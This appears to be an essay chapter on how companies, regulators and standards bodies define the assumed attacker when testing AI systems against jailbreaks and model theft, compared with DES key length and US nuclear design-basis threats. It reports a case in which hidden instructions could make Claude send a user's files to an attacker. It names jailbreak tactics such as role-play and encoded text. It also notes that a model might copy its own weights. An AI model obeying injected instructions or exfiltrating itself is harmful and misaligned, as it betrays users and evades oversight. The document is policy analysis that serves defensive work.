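People outside these arrangements can still find jailbreaks, but a company's threat model affects whether it wants to hear about them. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it offered rewards for universal jailbreaks that got past its biological safeguards. Testers had to demonstrate the jailbreaks on questions the company chose, and new participants had to apply for an invitation. Anthropic also stated that the protections did not aim to stop jailbreaks that weren't universal, so a method that got only one dangerous answer was outside their scope.

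A company's choice of which reports to reward also affects what it later learns about attacks. If it pays only for universal jailbreaks, it will collect better evidence about novices than about experts who need only one answer. That evidence may then seem to confirm that the company was right to worry about novices.

Prompt injection can also be hard to classify as a safety or security problem. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Anthropic that hidden instructions could make Claude send a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic closed the report as out of scope within about an hour, saying it concerned the model's safety and was not a security vulnerability. A few days later, the company told Rehberger that such data theft was in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

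Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the whole system of jailbreak disclosure broken. If a company rejects a researcher's report, the researcher can publish the method, but other people can then use it until the company blocks it. Keeping quiet protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw, and it leaves customers and regulators uninformed. Even a narrow finding can matter a great deal, as the export controls on Fable 5 showed.

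## What laws and certification standards say about the attacker

When each company picks the attacker for its own tests, buyers can't compare the results, and each company sets the test it has to pass. An outside rule could solve both problems by requiring every company to test against the same attacker. Scores for different chatbots would then be comparable, and no developer could improve its score by assuming a weaker attacker.

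*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) shows how much companies leave open when they write their own rules. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Several measured their risk against that of their competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together. The scores depend on SaferAI's judgment and cover only written policies, not companies' conduct. A company that copied the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so stronger commitments were possible.

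An outside rule helps only if it describes an attacker, but most existing rules leave much of that description to the company.

### "Appropriate" security in the EU's AI Act

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act turns some of its ethical principles for AI into binding requirements for high-risk systems. These systems include software that screens job applicants. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires them to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance.

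Article 15 of the EU AI Act lists kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but doesn't specify how much skill, money or time the attacker has. One developer could test a hiring tool against a lone applicant making a casual attempt, another could test against a well-funded criminal group, and both could call their security appropriate.

The meaning of "unauthorised third parties" is open to dispute. Someone who breaks into a hiring tool clearly qualifies. An applicant who hides instructions in a résumé had permission to submit the résumé, but not to give the software instructions. A dishonest employee of the developer may not be a third party.

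The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, comes closer to describing an attacker. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that weren't built for this purpose if they lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images "without requiring significant technical modification". A developer therefore has to stop someone who rewords a prompt, but perhaps not someone who retrains the model. The amendment doesn't define "significant", which matters most for open-weight models, because retraining them can be cheap and easy.

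### The standard meant to fill in the details

A committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is supposed to turn Article 15 into a standard companies can follow. Its draft, *prEN 18282*, covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. If the Commission cites the final version in the EU's official journal, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

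The May 2026 draft says it will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a defense is adequate. Its section on adversarial testing includes a clause called "Attacker knowledge assumptions", so the committee recognizes that a test needs such assumptions. The clause can't go into much detail, because it shares a page with parts of at least three others. The introduction also lets companies use another measure when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, and justify it in their documentation.

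The draft is more up to date than the law. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 doesn't name, and has a separate clause on threats to generative AI. But it still defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", the restriction that Gilmer and colleagues found hard to justify in practice. Larger changes can count as "model evasion", which the draft defines more broadly.

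The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the UK and Türkiye. Denmark's standards body provides the secretariat for the working group that wrote the draft. National bodies rely on volunteer experts, who often work for companies that will have to follow the standard. These experts know the technology well, but their employers would save money if the standard assumed a weak attacker.

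Outsiders could object to the draft during a public consultation that ran until July 15, 2026, according to DIN (2026), Germany's standards body. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft, which is little for a company but may deter a member of the public who wants to know which attacker the standard assumes.

A good objection may also come too late to change the first edition. To speed up their AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft with a positive consultation result could skip the final vote, and that they would leave comments from the consultation for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, the committee could agree that the attacker in the draft is too weak and still publish the standard unchanged. CEN and CENELEC call the arrangement exceptional and temporary.

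The standard is due in January 2027. Because it and other standards were late, lawmakers postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the change took effect on July 27.

A system that is on the market before its deadline doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. A developer could start selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 and still sell the same design in 2029 without testing it against any attacker the standard describes.

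Some products can comply without using the AI standard. Under the amended act, a high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting those of Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act's central requirement is again an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity.

### The attackers named in the EU's code of practice

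Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate obligations, which they can meet by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code doesn't bring the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonized standard, but it is more specific about attackers than Article 15.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, requires companies that sign the code to set a "Security Goal". Each company must state which threat actors its security is meant to stop from stealing its models or gaining unauthorized access to them. The list must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The company decides whether it expects an attack by a state, and how much skill, money and time to assume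 each attacker has.

A signatory to the code can exclude all sophisticated insiders from its security standard, as Anthropic did, only if it still covers less sophisticated ones. Whatever security goal a company sets, the code also requires some protections, such as background checks on people who might get access to unreleased weights. A company can substitute another measure only if it achieves the same objective. The code counts the AI model itself as a possible insider, because a model might try to copy its own weights to another computer.

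The Security Goal doesn't cover jailbreaks. For those, the code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the company's testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous help out of the model as the attackers in its own risk scenarios. If a scenario involves a novice, the testers therefore only have to match a novice. The code also requires "state-of-the-art" testing methods, which could push the company to test against a stronger attacker, but it doesn't set a number of attempts or a budget.

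The code describes the testers in more detail than the attackers. Testers need relevant expertise, such as three years of experience, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which gives one person working full time about 160 hours. That is roughly three times the average time people needed to beat all eight levels of Anthropic's public challenge. But UK AISI took months to develop its automated attack, so a 20-day test could easily have missed it. The same 20 days also have to cover both what the model can do and how well it resists jailbreaks.

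Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to an earlier one that the company has shown to be safe, or the company can't find anyone qualified. The company must also explain its Security Goal to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and may redact only what national security law requires. The company still chooses the attacker, but the AI Office can see and challenge that choice.

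The Commission appointed the code's lead drafters, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They describe themselves as independent experts, and took comments from AI companies and civil society. In a statement published with the code, they warned that the AI Office had too few people. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and noted that nobody there was assigned to follow the latest advances in AI. An understaffed office may not have time to question a weak threat model.

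### California, NIST and the UK

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. The policy must explain how the company protects unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders, but the law doesn't specify how capable an attacker the company should assume. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

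The fine makes a company's promises about attackers enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to keep them vague, because a promise to stop "relevant" attackers is much harder to break than one that specifies the attacker's budget and time limit.

The first draft of NIST's AI 800-1, its guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, included an objective to assess the risk of model theft by "relevant threat actors", according to comments from the think tank IAPS. IAPS asked for more detailed guidance on theft. It also recommended that NIST consider what a model can do with outside tools, because an attacker using them may achieve more than a test of the model alone suggests.

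The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires developers to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks". They must analyze the threats to their systems, but the code doesn't set a minimum strength for the attackers they consider. Operators choose their protections by weighing factors including cost and their "corporate risk tolerance", so an operator willing to accept more risk can justify defending against a weaker attacker. The code recommends using independent security testers but doesn't require it.

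The government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos, to write the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, and its officials reviewed each draft. The guide explains that the code would become the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* reports that the resulting standard requires security testing before release, including under adversarial conditions. HackerOne sells such testing, so it has an interest in emphasizing that requirement.

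| Text | Legal force | How it treats the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, from December 2027 at the earliest | "Appropriate" security |
| EU code, theft of models | Voluntary | Names non-state outsiders and insiders; the company must name any others |
| EU code, jailbreaks | Voluntary | "Sufficiently robust"; the company writes the scenarios |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Mentions insiders and outsiders; the company writes the policy |
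| NIST AI 800-1, first draft | Voluntary | "Relevant threat actors" |
| UK code | Voluntary | The company must analyze threats; no minimum strength |

### Scoring the effort an attack takes

Makers of conventional security products have long had a more exact method. Evaluators for Common Criteria, an international system for certifying products such as smart cards and firewalls, measure attack potential by scoring an attack on five factors and adding up the points. The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which is also the international standard ISO/IEC 18045, describes the method.

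| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three months, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
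| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialized, 7 for custom-built, 9 for several custom-built kinds |

The total shows how capable an attacker has to be. A product is only as strong as the easiest attack that works against it.

| Points for the easiest attack | Attacker needed | Strongest attacker the product resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-basic | Basic |
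| 14 to 19 | Moderate | Enhanced-basic |
| 20 to 24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | High |

In a made-up example, an expert spends three months developing a jailbreak for a chatbot, mostly by practicing on open-weight models, and needs access to the chatbot itself for three weeks. The expert uses public information and writes extensive attack software, which counts as specialized equipment. The expert then posts the finished prompt on a forum, where someone with no technical skill copies it. These scores are illustrative and don't come from an evaluation laboratory.

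| Factor | Person who discovers the jailbreak | Person who copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 1 |

If this is the easiest attack, the chatbot resists a moderate attacker until the expert posts the prompt, and then it resists nobody, although the chatbot hasn't changed. The score from before the post is useful to a developer that can block a leaked jailbreak within hours, but the developer of an open-weight model should plan for the score from after it.

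Small changes in judgment can also move a product to another level. If the evaluator gave the expert one month instead of three, the total would be 18, and the chatbot would resist only an enhanced-basic attacker. Evaluators can still disagree about the attacker, but under this method they have to show which factor they disagree about.

Common Criteria also doesn't fully settle who chooses the attacker. A product's maker usually proposes a level of resistance in a document called a security target, but a government or group of buyers can set the level in advance for a whole class of products in a protection profile. These documents also state how far to trust insiders. Common Criteria's *Errata / Interpretation for CC:2022* (2025) notes that they typically assume administrators always follow the rules. Buyers can at least find that assumption in writing, whereas people had to argue over whom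 Anthropic's footnote on insiders covered.

Once the level is set, evaluators aren't expected to test vulnerabilities that only a more capable attacker could exploit, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022). A certified product may therefore have serious weaknesses beyond that level, just as a robustness certificate doesn't cover changes beyond its bound.

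ISO/IEC 19989 extends the evaluation method to biometric systems, such as fingerprint and face recognition, which now rely heavily on AI. It covers attacks that use fake fingers or masks. Even someone copying such an attack needs some materials and practice, because they usually have to make an object and hold it up to a sensor. Copying a jailbreak takes almost no effort, so it is more important to say whose effort the score describes. The draft European standard for high-risk AI addresses at least one of the five factors, the attacker's knowledge, but its table of contents lists no clause on attack potential.

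### A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tests every model against the same attacks and does not score how hard each attack is. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes version 0.5 of the consortium's jailbreak benchmark. Testers first measure how safely a model answers ordinary harmful requests. They then apply a standard set of jailbreaks, such as role-playing and encoded text, and use the same automated judge to assess both sets of answers. The drop in the safety score is called the "Resilience Gap".

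The jailbreaks lowered the average score by 19.81 percentage points across 39 text models and by 25.27 points across five systems that also accept images. They succeeded at least sometimes against every model, and 35 of the 39 text models received a lower safety grade. Because every model faced the same attacks, a buyer can compare these results more easily than companies' own figures.

A buyer needs to know a model's safety score under attack as well as how far the score fell, because the drop alone can mislead. Suppose one model's score falls from 95% to 75% under attack and another's falls from 60% to 50%. The second model's drop is half as large, but it gives far more harmful answers in both tests.

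The standard attacks also don't adapt to a model's defenses, so the benchmark in effect tests against an attacker who collects known jailbreaks and tries them. MLCommons found that the same tactic could work well on one model and poorly on another, so whoever selects the tactics can affect which model scores better.

A working group of researchers and engineers from universities and companies makes that selection, in partnership with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government agency IMDA. Anyone can join and submit new jailbreaks. Open membership makes it harder for one company to choose an attacker that suits its own model, but companies can generally assign more staff to this work than universities or charities can.

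MLCommons designed the benchmark to fit ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI, and suggests that organizations use the results to set their own resilience targets. Each organization therefore decides how many attacks may succeed, although MLCommons chooses the attacks.

### Whether fixed rules go out of date

Critics of fixed rules point out that attackers improve faster than committees can revise the rules. The EU has already had this problem with a threshold in the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The threshold covered only a handful of models when the act passed, but the code's drafters warned in 2025 that it might cover hundreds of models within a few years. They had written the code for about 5 to 15 companies.

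Common Criteria has changed slowly. Its 2022 edition was the first major revision since 2017 (Common Criteria, 2022). Developers can also train their models to resist a published set of attacks, so scores on a fixed benchmark may improve steadily while new jailbreaks work as well as ever.

Supporters can reply that committees can keep a rule's main text stable and put the details that change fastest in guidance, which they can revise more often. For example, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains how to score attacks on one kind of product, and a second version (2025) followed 18 months later. The EU AI code's drafters wanted reviews about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

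Those intervals would still be long for AI. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimates, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months. Guidance that lists particular tools or attacks could be badly out of date before its first revision.

A scoring method stays useful longer than a list of attacks because evaluators can score new attacks without changing the scale. Suppose the imaginary jailbreak once took an expert three months to develop, but an AI agent now lets a proficient person do it in one week. Time falls from 10 points to 1 and expertise from 6 to 3, so the total drops from 24 to 12, and the chatbot now resists only a basic attacker.

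Evaluators do have to repeat the scoring, however. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security tells them to search public vulnerability databases again if their last search was 30 days or more before their final report. This keeps the evidence current until the product is certified. A jailbreak posted a week after certification would require a new evaluation, and by then the developer of a hosted chatbot may also have changed the model.

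## How the assumed attacker was disputed in encryption and nuclear security

Two US agencies set an assumed attacker's strength decades before anyone tried to do so for chatbots, and public records show what followed. In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, chose the key length for a national encryption standard, which largely determined how much an attacker would have to spend to break it. Later that decade, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began specifying the armed attackers that nuclear power plants must be able to stop.

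### A key of 56 bits

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) scrambles a message using a secret key, and only someone with the same key can unscramble it. The bureau published the method in 1975, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, so everything depended on the key. A DES key consists of 56 bits, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 million billion. An attacker who has part of a message in both its original and its encrypted form can try one key after another until one fits. The longest this can take is

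2⁵⁶ ÷ number of keys tested per second

and on average the attacker needs half that time. Every extra bit doubles the work.

The bureau's own test equipment would have needed about 17,000 years to try every key. But in August 1976 Whitfield Diffie of Stanford University told a workshop at the bureau about a much faster machine that he and his colleague Martin Hellman had designed. It would have a million chips, each testing a million keys per second. It would try every key in 20 hours and find the right key after 10 hours on average.

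In 1977, Diffie and Hellman published their design for a machine to find keys. They put the cost at $20 million, or about $5,000 per key if the machine found 4,000 keys in about four and a half years of continuous use. They expected the cost per key to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years. Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, notes that the key length had been controversial since its announcement.

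They wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits. The same $20 million machine would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

### The bureau's reply

The bureau's answer appears in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976). The workshop had 20 outside participants from industry, universities and government. It concluded that a machine able to try every key in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990. Manufacturers doubted that chips both as fast as needed and as cheap as Diffie and Hellman assumed were available yet. The workshop estimated that a million-chip machine would cost $72 million and have a 10% to 20% chance of success.

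The conclusion depended heavily on the one-day limit. The participants had also considered a slower machine that would cost $13.5 million, could be ready by 1982 and would try every key in three months. They gave it a 60% chance of success, but the workshop's summary left it out. Three months is too long for an attacker who wants to read tomorrow's payment orders, but the delay would hardly matter to someone who had copied an archive. The workshop's chairman had pointed out that some users would encrypt records for permanent storage.

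The participants also discussed how hard it would be to build a stronger defense. Manufacturers said the existing design was already close to the most they could fit on one chip, and that a longer key might delay production by one or two years. Diffie replied that only about a fifth of the circuitry depended on the key. The bureau kept the 56-bit key.

Diffie was less worried about criminals than about the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. Asked whether anybody could build such a machine in secret, he said the NSA could do it through its own channels. But NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* recounts that many technical staff from the bureau, the NSA and IBM, which had designed the method, helped with the standard. In 1978 a US Senate committee reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. An agency with an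 interest in reading encrypted messages had helped decide how strong the encryption would be. Outsiders could check the arithmetic about keys and chips, but they couldn't check the NSA's reasons or what machines it had.

### From a paper design to a working machine

Estimates of the cost of breaking DES fell as chips improved. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Michael Wiener, 1994) described a $1 million machine in detail, using only mature technology so that nobody could dismiss the design as a guess about the future. US officials still described breaking DES as far more expensive than outside researchers thought.

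The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine with Cryptography Research and Advanced Wireless Technologies to test how hard it was to break DES encryption. Cryptography Research's *DES Key Search Project* reports that the machine cost less than $250,000 and found the key to a test message in 56 hours in July 1998. An average search would have taken about four and a half days.

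| Design or machine | Cost | Average time to find a key |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's design, 1976 | $20 million | 10 hours |
| The bureau's workshop, possible by 1982 | $13.5 million | 6 weeks |
| The bureau's workshop, possible by 1990 | $72 million | 10 hours |
| Wiener's design, 1994 | $1 million | 3.5 hours |
| EFF's machine, 1998 | Under $250,000 | 4.5 days |

Despite EFF's success, the bureau's experts may well have been right that Diffie and Hellman's 1976 price of $20 million was too low. Measured by cost multiplied by average search time, EFF's machine was only about 7 times cheaper than the 1976 design, or about 20 times after inflation, although Diffie and Hellman had expected a hundredfold improvement in ten years. The comparison is rough, partly because EFF's small project was much less efficient than Wiener's design.

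Even so, they forecast that DES would last only until about 1990, and it was still the national standard in 1998. In a foreword to EFF's book about the machine, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using DES for decades because they had invested so much in equipment. The bureau therefore needed to plan for the attackers of the 1990s and later, and a 56-bit key was too short for that even by its own experts' figures.

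NIST had announced its search for a replacement in January 1997, before EFF's demonstration. In 1999, after the demonstration, it restricted ordinary DES to older systems. In 2001 it adopted a successor with keys of at least 128 bits, the minimum that Diffie and Hellman had asked for 25 years earlier.

### The attacker a nuclear plant must stop

The NRC calls its assumed attacker the "design basis threat". For every plant, the NRC sets the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics in advance, much as a Common Criteria protection profile sets a level of resistance for a class of products. The NRC wrote the first version in the late 1970s. It added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a driver's intrusion into a nuclear site, both in 1993, and made the assumed attacker stronger again in April 2003 in response to the September 11, 2001 attacks.

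The design basis threat is weaker than the worst attack the NRC can imagine. A 1967 rule exempts plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", a phrase its writers chose with a Cuban attack on Florida in mind. The NRC also considers some attacks, such as those from the air, too much for private guards. The public can read a general description of the threat, but the number of attackers and the list of weapons are secret.

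*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines how the NRC made the 2003 revision. GAO investigates federal agencies for Congress and had access to the secret details. It found the process generally logical. NRC specialists read intelligence reports and considered who had used each weapon or tactic, where, how often and against what kind of target. They then made recommendations to the commissioners, who decided by majority vote.

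The specialists had little direct evidence, because terrorists had rarely attacked anything like a nuclear plant. They based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells. They also judged that several cells, like those of September 11, would not necessarily attack the same plant.

In January 2003 they sent a draft to other agencies, state governments and the nuclear industry, and asked the industry what the defenses would cost. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, objected to several parts of the draft.

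| Part of the threat | NEI's objection | The specialists' final recommendation | The commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A bomb that large was unlikely, and some sites had no room for barriers | The smaller size NEI had proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Defending against one of them would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year | Dropped several, kept others | Dropped two more |
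| Violent insider | $2 million to $8 million per site, plus $5 million a year | Kept | Kept, but vetting and monitoring staff could count as reducing the risk |

Across the 65 sites, NEI's estimate for that one weapon comes to $65 million to $455 million initially and up to $130 million a year afterwards. A regulator could reasonably consider these costs. The NRC also gave a non-financial reason for choosing the smaller bomb, which was that terrorists had rarely used one as large as the draft assumed.

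Its case for dropping the last two weapons was weaker. The specialists reported that one had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and that the other was easy to get and appeared in terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason for removing them in the document recording their decision. In written comments, one commissioner attributed such weapons to an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their use had become more likely but asked whether private guards could reasonably be expected to stop them.

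The Department of Energy, which protects comparable sites, assumed attackers could have several weapons that the NRC left out. Terrorists can get the same weapons whichever agency protects their target, so the difference probably reflects what each agency thought its guards could defend against.

### What GAO recommended and the NRC refused

GAO found that the process created the appearance of industry influence, because the specialists had made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. It did not conclude that the industry had dictated the assumed threat. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, which campaigns against government misconduct, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, telling Congress that GAO had documented "inappropriate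 influence".

GAO recommended that the specialists who assess the threat not also collect the industry's comments. It also wanted the commissioners to adopt explicit criteria for deciding which attacks were too much for private guards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) accepted the separation in its formal reply and said it had already assigned comment collection to other staff. GAO later recorded that recommendation as implemented.

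The NRC rejected explicit criteria because they could unduly restrict the commissioners' authority. So outsiders still could not tell whether the commissioners had left out a weapon because terrorists were unlikely to use it or because stopping it would cost too much.

In 2005, Congress passed a law requiring the NRC to reconsider the threat through a public rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service (2006) lists the proposed changes, which included attackers in several teams, attackers willing to die, and a vehicle bomb combined with another assault. Some of these were already in the secret 2003 version. The NRC completed the revised rule in 2007.

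### Mock attacks on real plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests plants by sending in mock attackers. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the NRC, reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that by 1998 these teams had achieved their objective at 27 of 57 plants, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. According to him, the industry then pressed the NRC to end the tests, which it did that summer. The NRC resumed them after its staff leaked their objections to the press, and Congress made them compulsory in 2005. About 5% to 10% of plants now fail each year.

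The mock attackers may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat, so passing is little evidence that a plant could stop a stronger attack. In 2006 the NRC was planning to offer harder tests, but only to plants that volunteered. GAO also watched three inspections and saw ways the tests might have been easier than the rules intended. At one site, an employee's gestures during a safety check may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would try to reach. The attacks typically began soon after the agreed start time. Each exercise ended as soon as the guards stopped the attackers, so the NRC sometimes didn't see how a plant's inner defenses would perform.

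### The revisions of 2026

The NRC now faces pressure from the opposite direction. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its security rules, and that October NEI sent it a letter recommending changes to the design basis threat. *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (Simonian, 2026) lists the 29 people who met to discuss the letter, 13 from the NRC and 16 from NEI, plant operators and a contractor. The letter and the discussion are not public, so critics can't dispute any particular change the industry requested.

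In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed new security rules in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which would change what counts as a failure without rewriting the design basis threat. Plants currently have to prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, they would have to prevent a release of radiation above a set dose, so an attack could damage the core without counting as a failure if the release stayed below the limit. The proposal would also remove the minimum of ten armed responders per site and let plants rely on the local police, though they would need the NRC's prior approval to rely on outside responders alone. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also relaxes drug-testing rules, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

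The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that plants would no longer have to prevent releases larger than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC says in its proposal that existing reactors could comply by continuing to prevent core damage, and that the broader goal suits new designs that may not have a conventional core. Miranda McGuire of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors, calls the framework responsible.

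Lyman also reports that in April 2026 the commissioners decided to replace NRC-run mock attacks with exercises that plants run on their own while the NRC observes, starting by 2028. If so, plants could face a weaker attacker in tests even if the written description of the attacker stayed the same.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Anyone can calculate how much work it takes to find an encryption key by trying every possibility. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, and an attacker who tries them all is certain to find the right one. No complete list of jailbreaks exists, so FAR.AI could search only combinations of techniques it already knew, and somebody may invent a new one at any time. Chatbot developers also have no defense comparable to a longer key. Going from 56 to 128 bits multiplies the work of trying every key by 2⁷², or almost five thousand billion billion, and honest users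 barely notice. A stricter classifier makes jailbreaking harder by an amount nobody can calculate in advance, and it may refuse more legitimate requests.

Key length sets only the maximum cost of an attack, though, because a mathematician might find a shortcut. The calculation was useful for DES because, as Wiener noted in 1994, trying every key was still the most practical attack after two decades of research. Nearly all jailbreaks are shortcuts, so estimates of their cost are less certain. Diffie and Hellman and the bureau's workshop disagreed by a factor of 3.6 about the price of a million-chip machine, while FAR.AI's estimates for jailbreaking Grok 4.5 varied by a factor of about 40 depending on what the attacker was assumed to do.

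Diffie and Hellman could also publish their evidence in full, because a reader would still need millions of dollars to use it. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it, so researchers such as those at UK AISI withhold parts of the method. As a result, most readers cannot check the result.

AI developers are in much the same position as the NRC on secrecy and cost. Anthropic withholds details of its biological threat models and has said it can't yet stop sophisticated insiders. When a company assumes a weak attacker, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has evidence that stronger ones are unlikely or doesn't want to pay to stop them. GAO could investigate that question at the NRC because it compared the specialists' recommendations from before and after the industry commented. A reviewer who sees only a company's finished threat model can't make that comparison.

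The nuclear case is a worse guide to how many attacks an AI developer should expect. Terrorists have to bring people and weapons to the plant, where the police may notice them, and they can't post a successful assault on a forum for others to copy. An AI developer faces far more attempts, but it can also learn from them. Anthropic can study thousands of real attempts to misuse its models, while the NRC had to infer the size of an attack on a nuclear plant from attacks on other targets.

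The NRC can also leave the strongest attackers to others. When it decided that private guards couldn't stop every threat, it told its staff to work with the Department of Homeland Security and other authorities on attacks beyond the design basis threat. An AI company that excludes state-backed thieves from its threat model may have no similar arrangement with a government.
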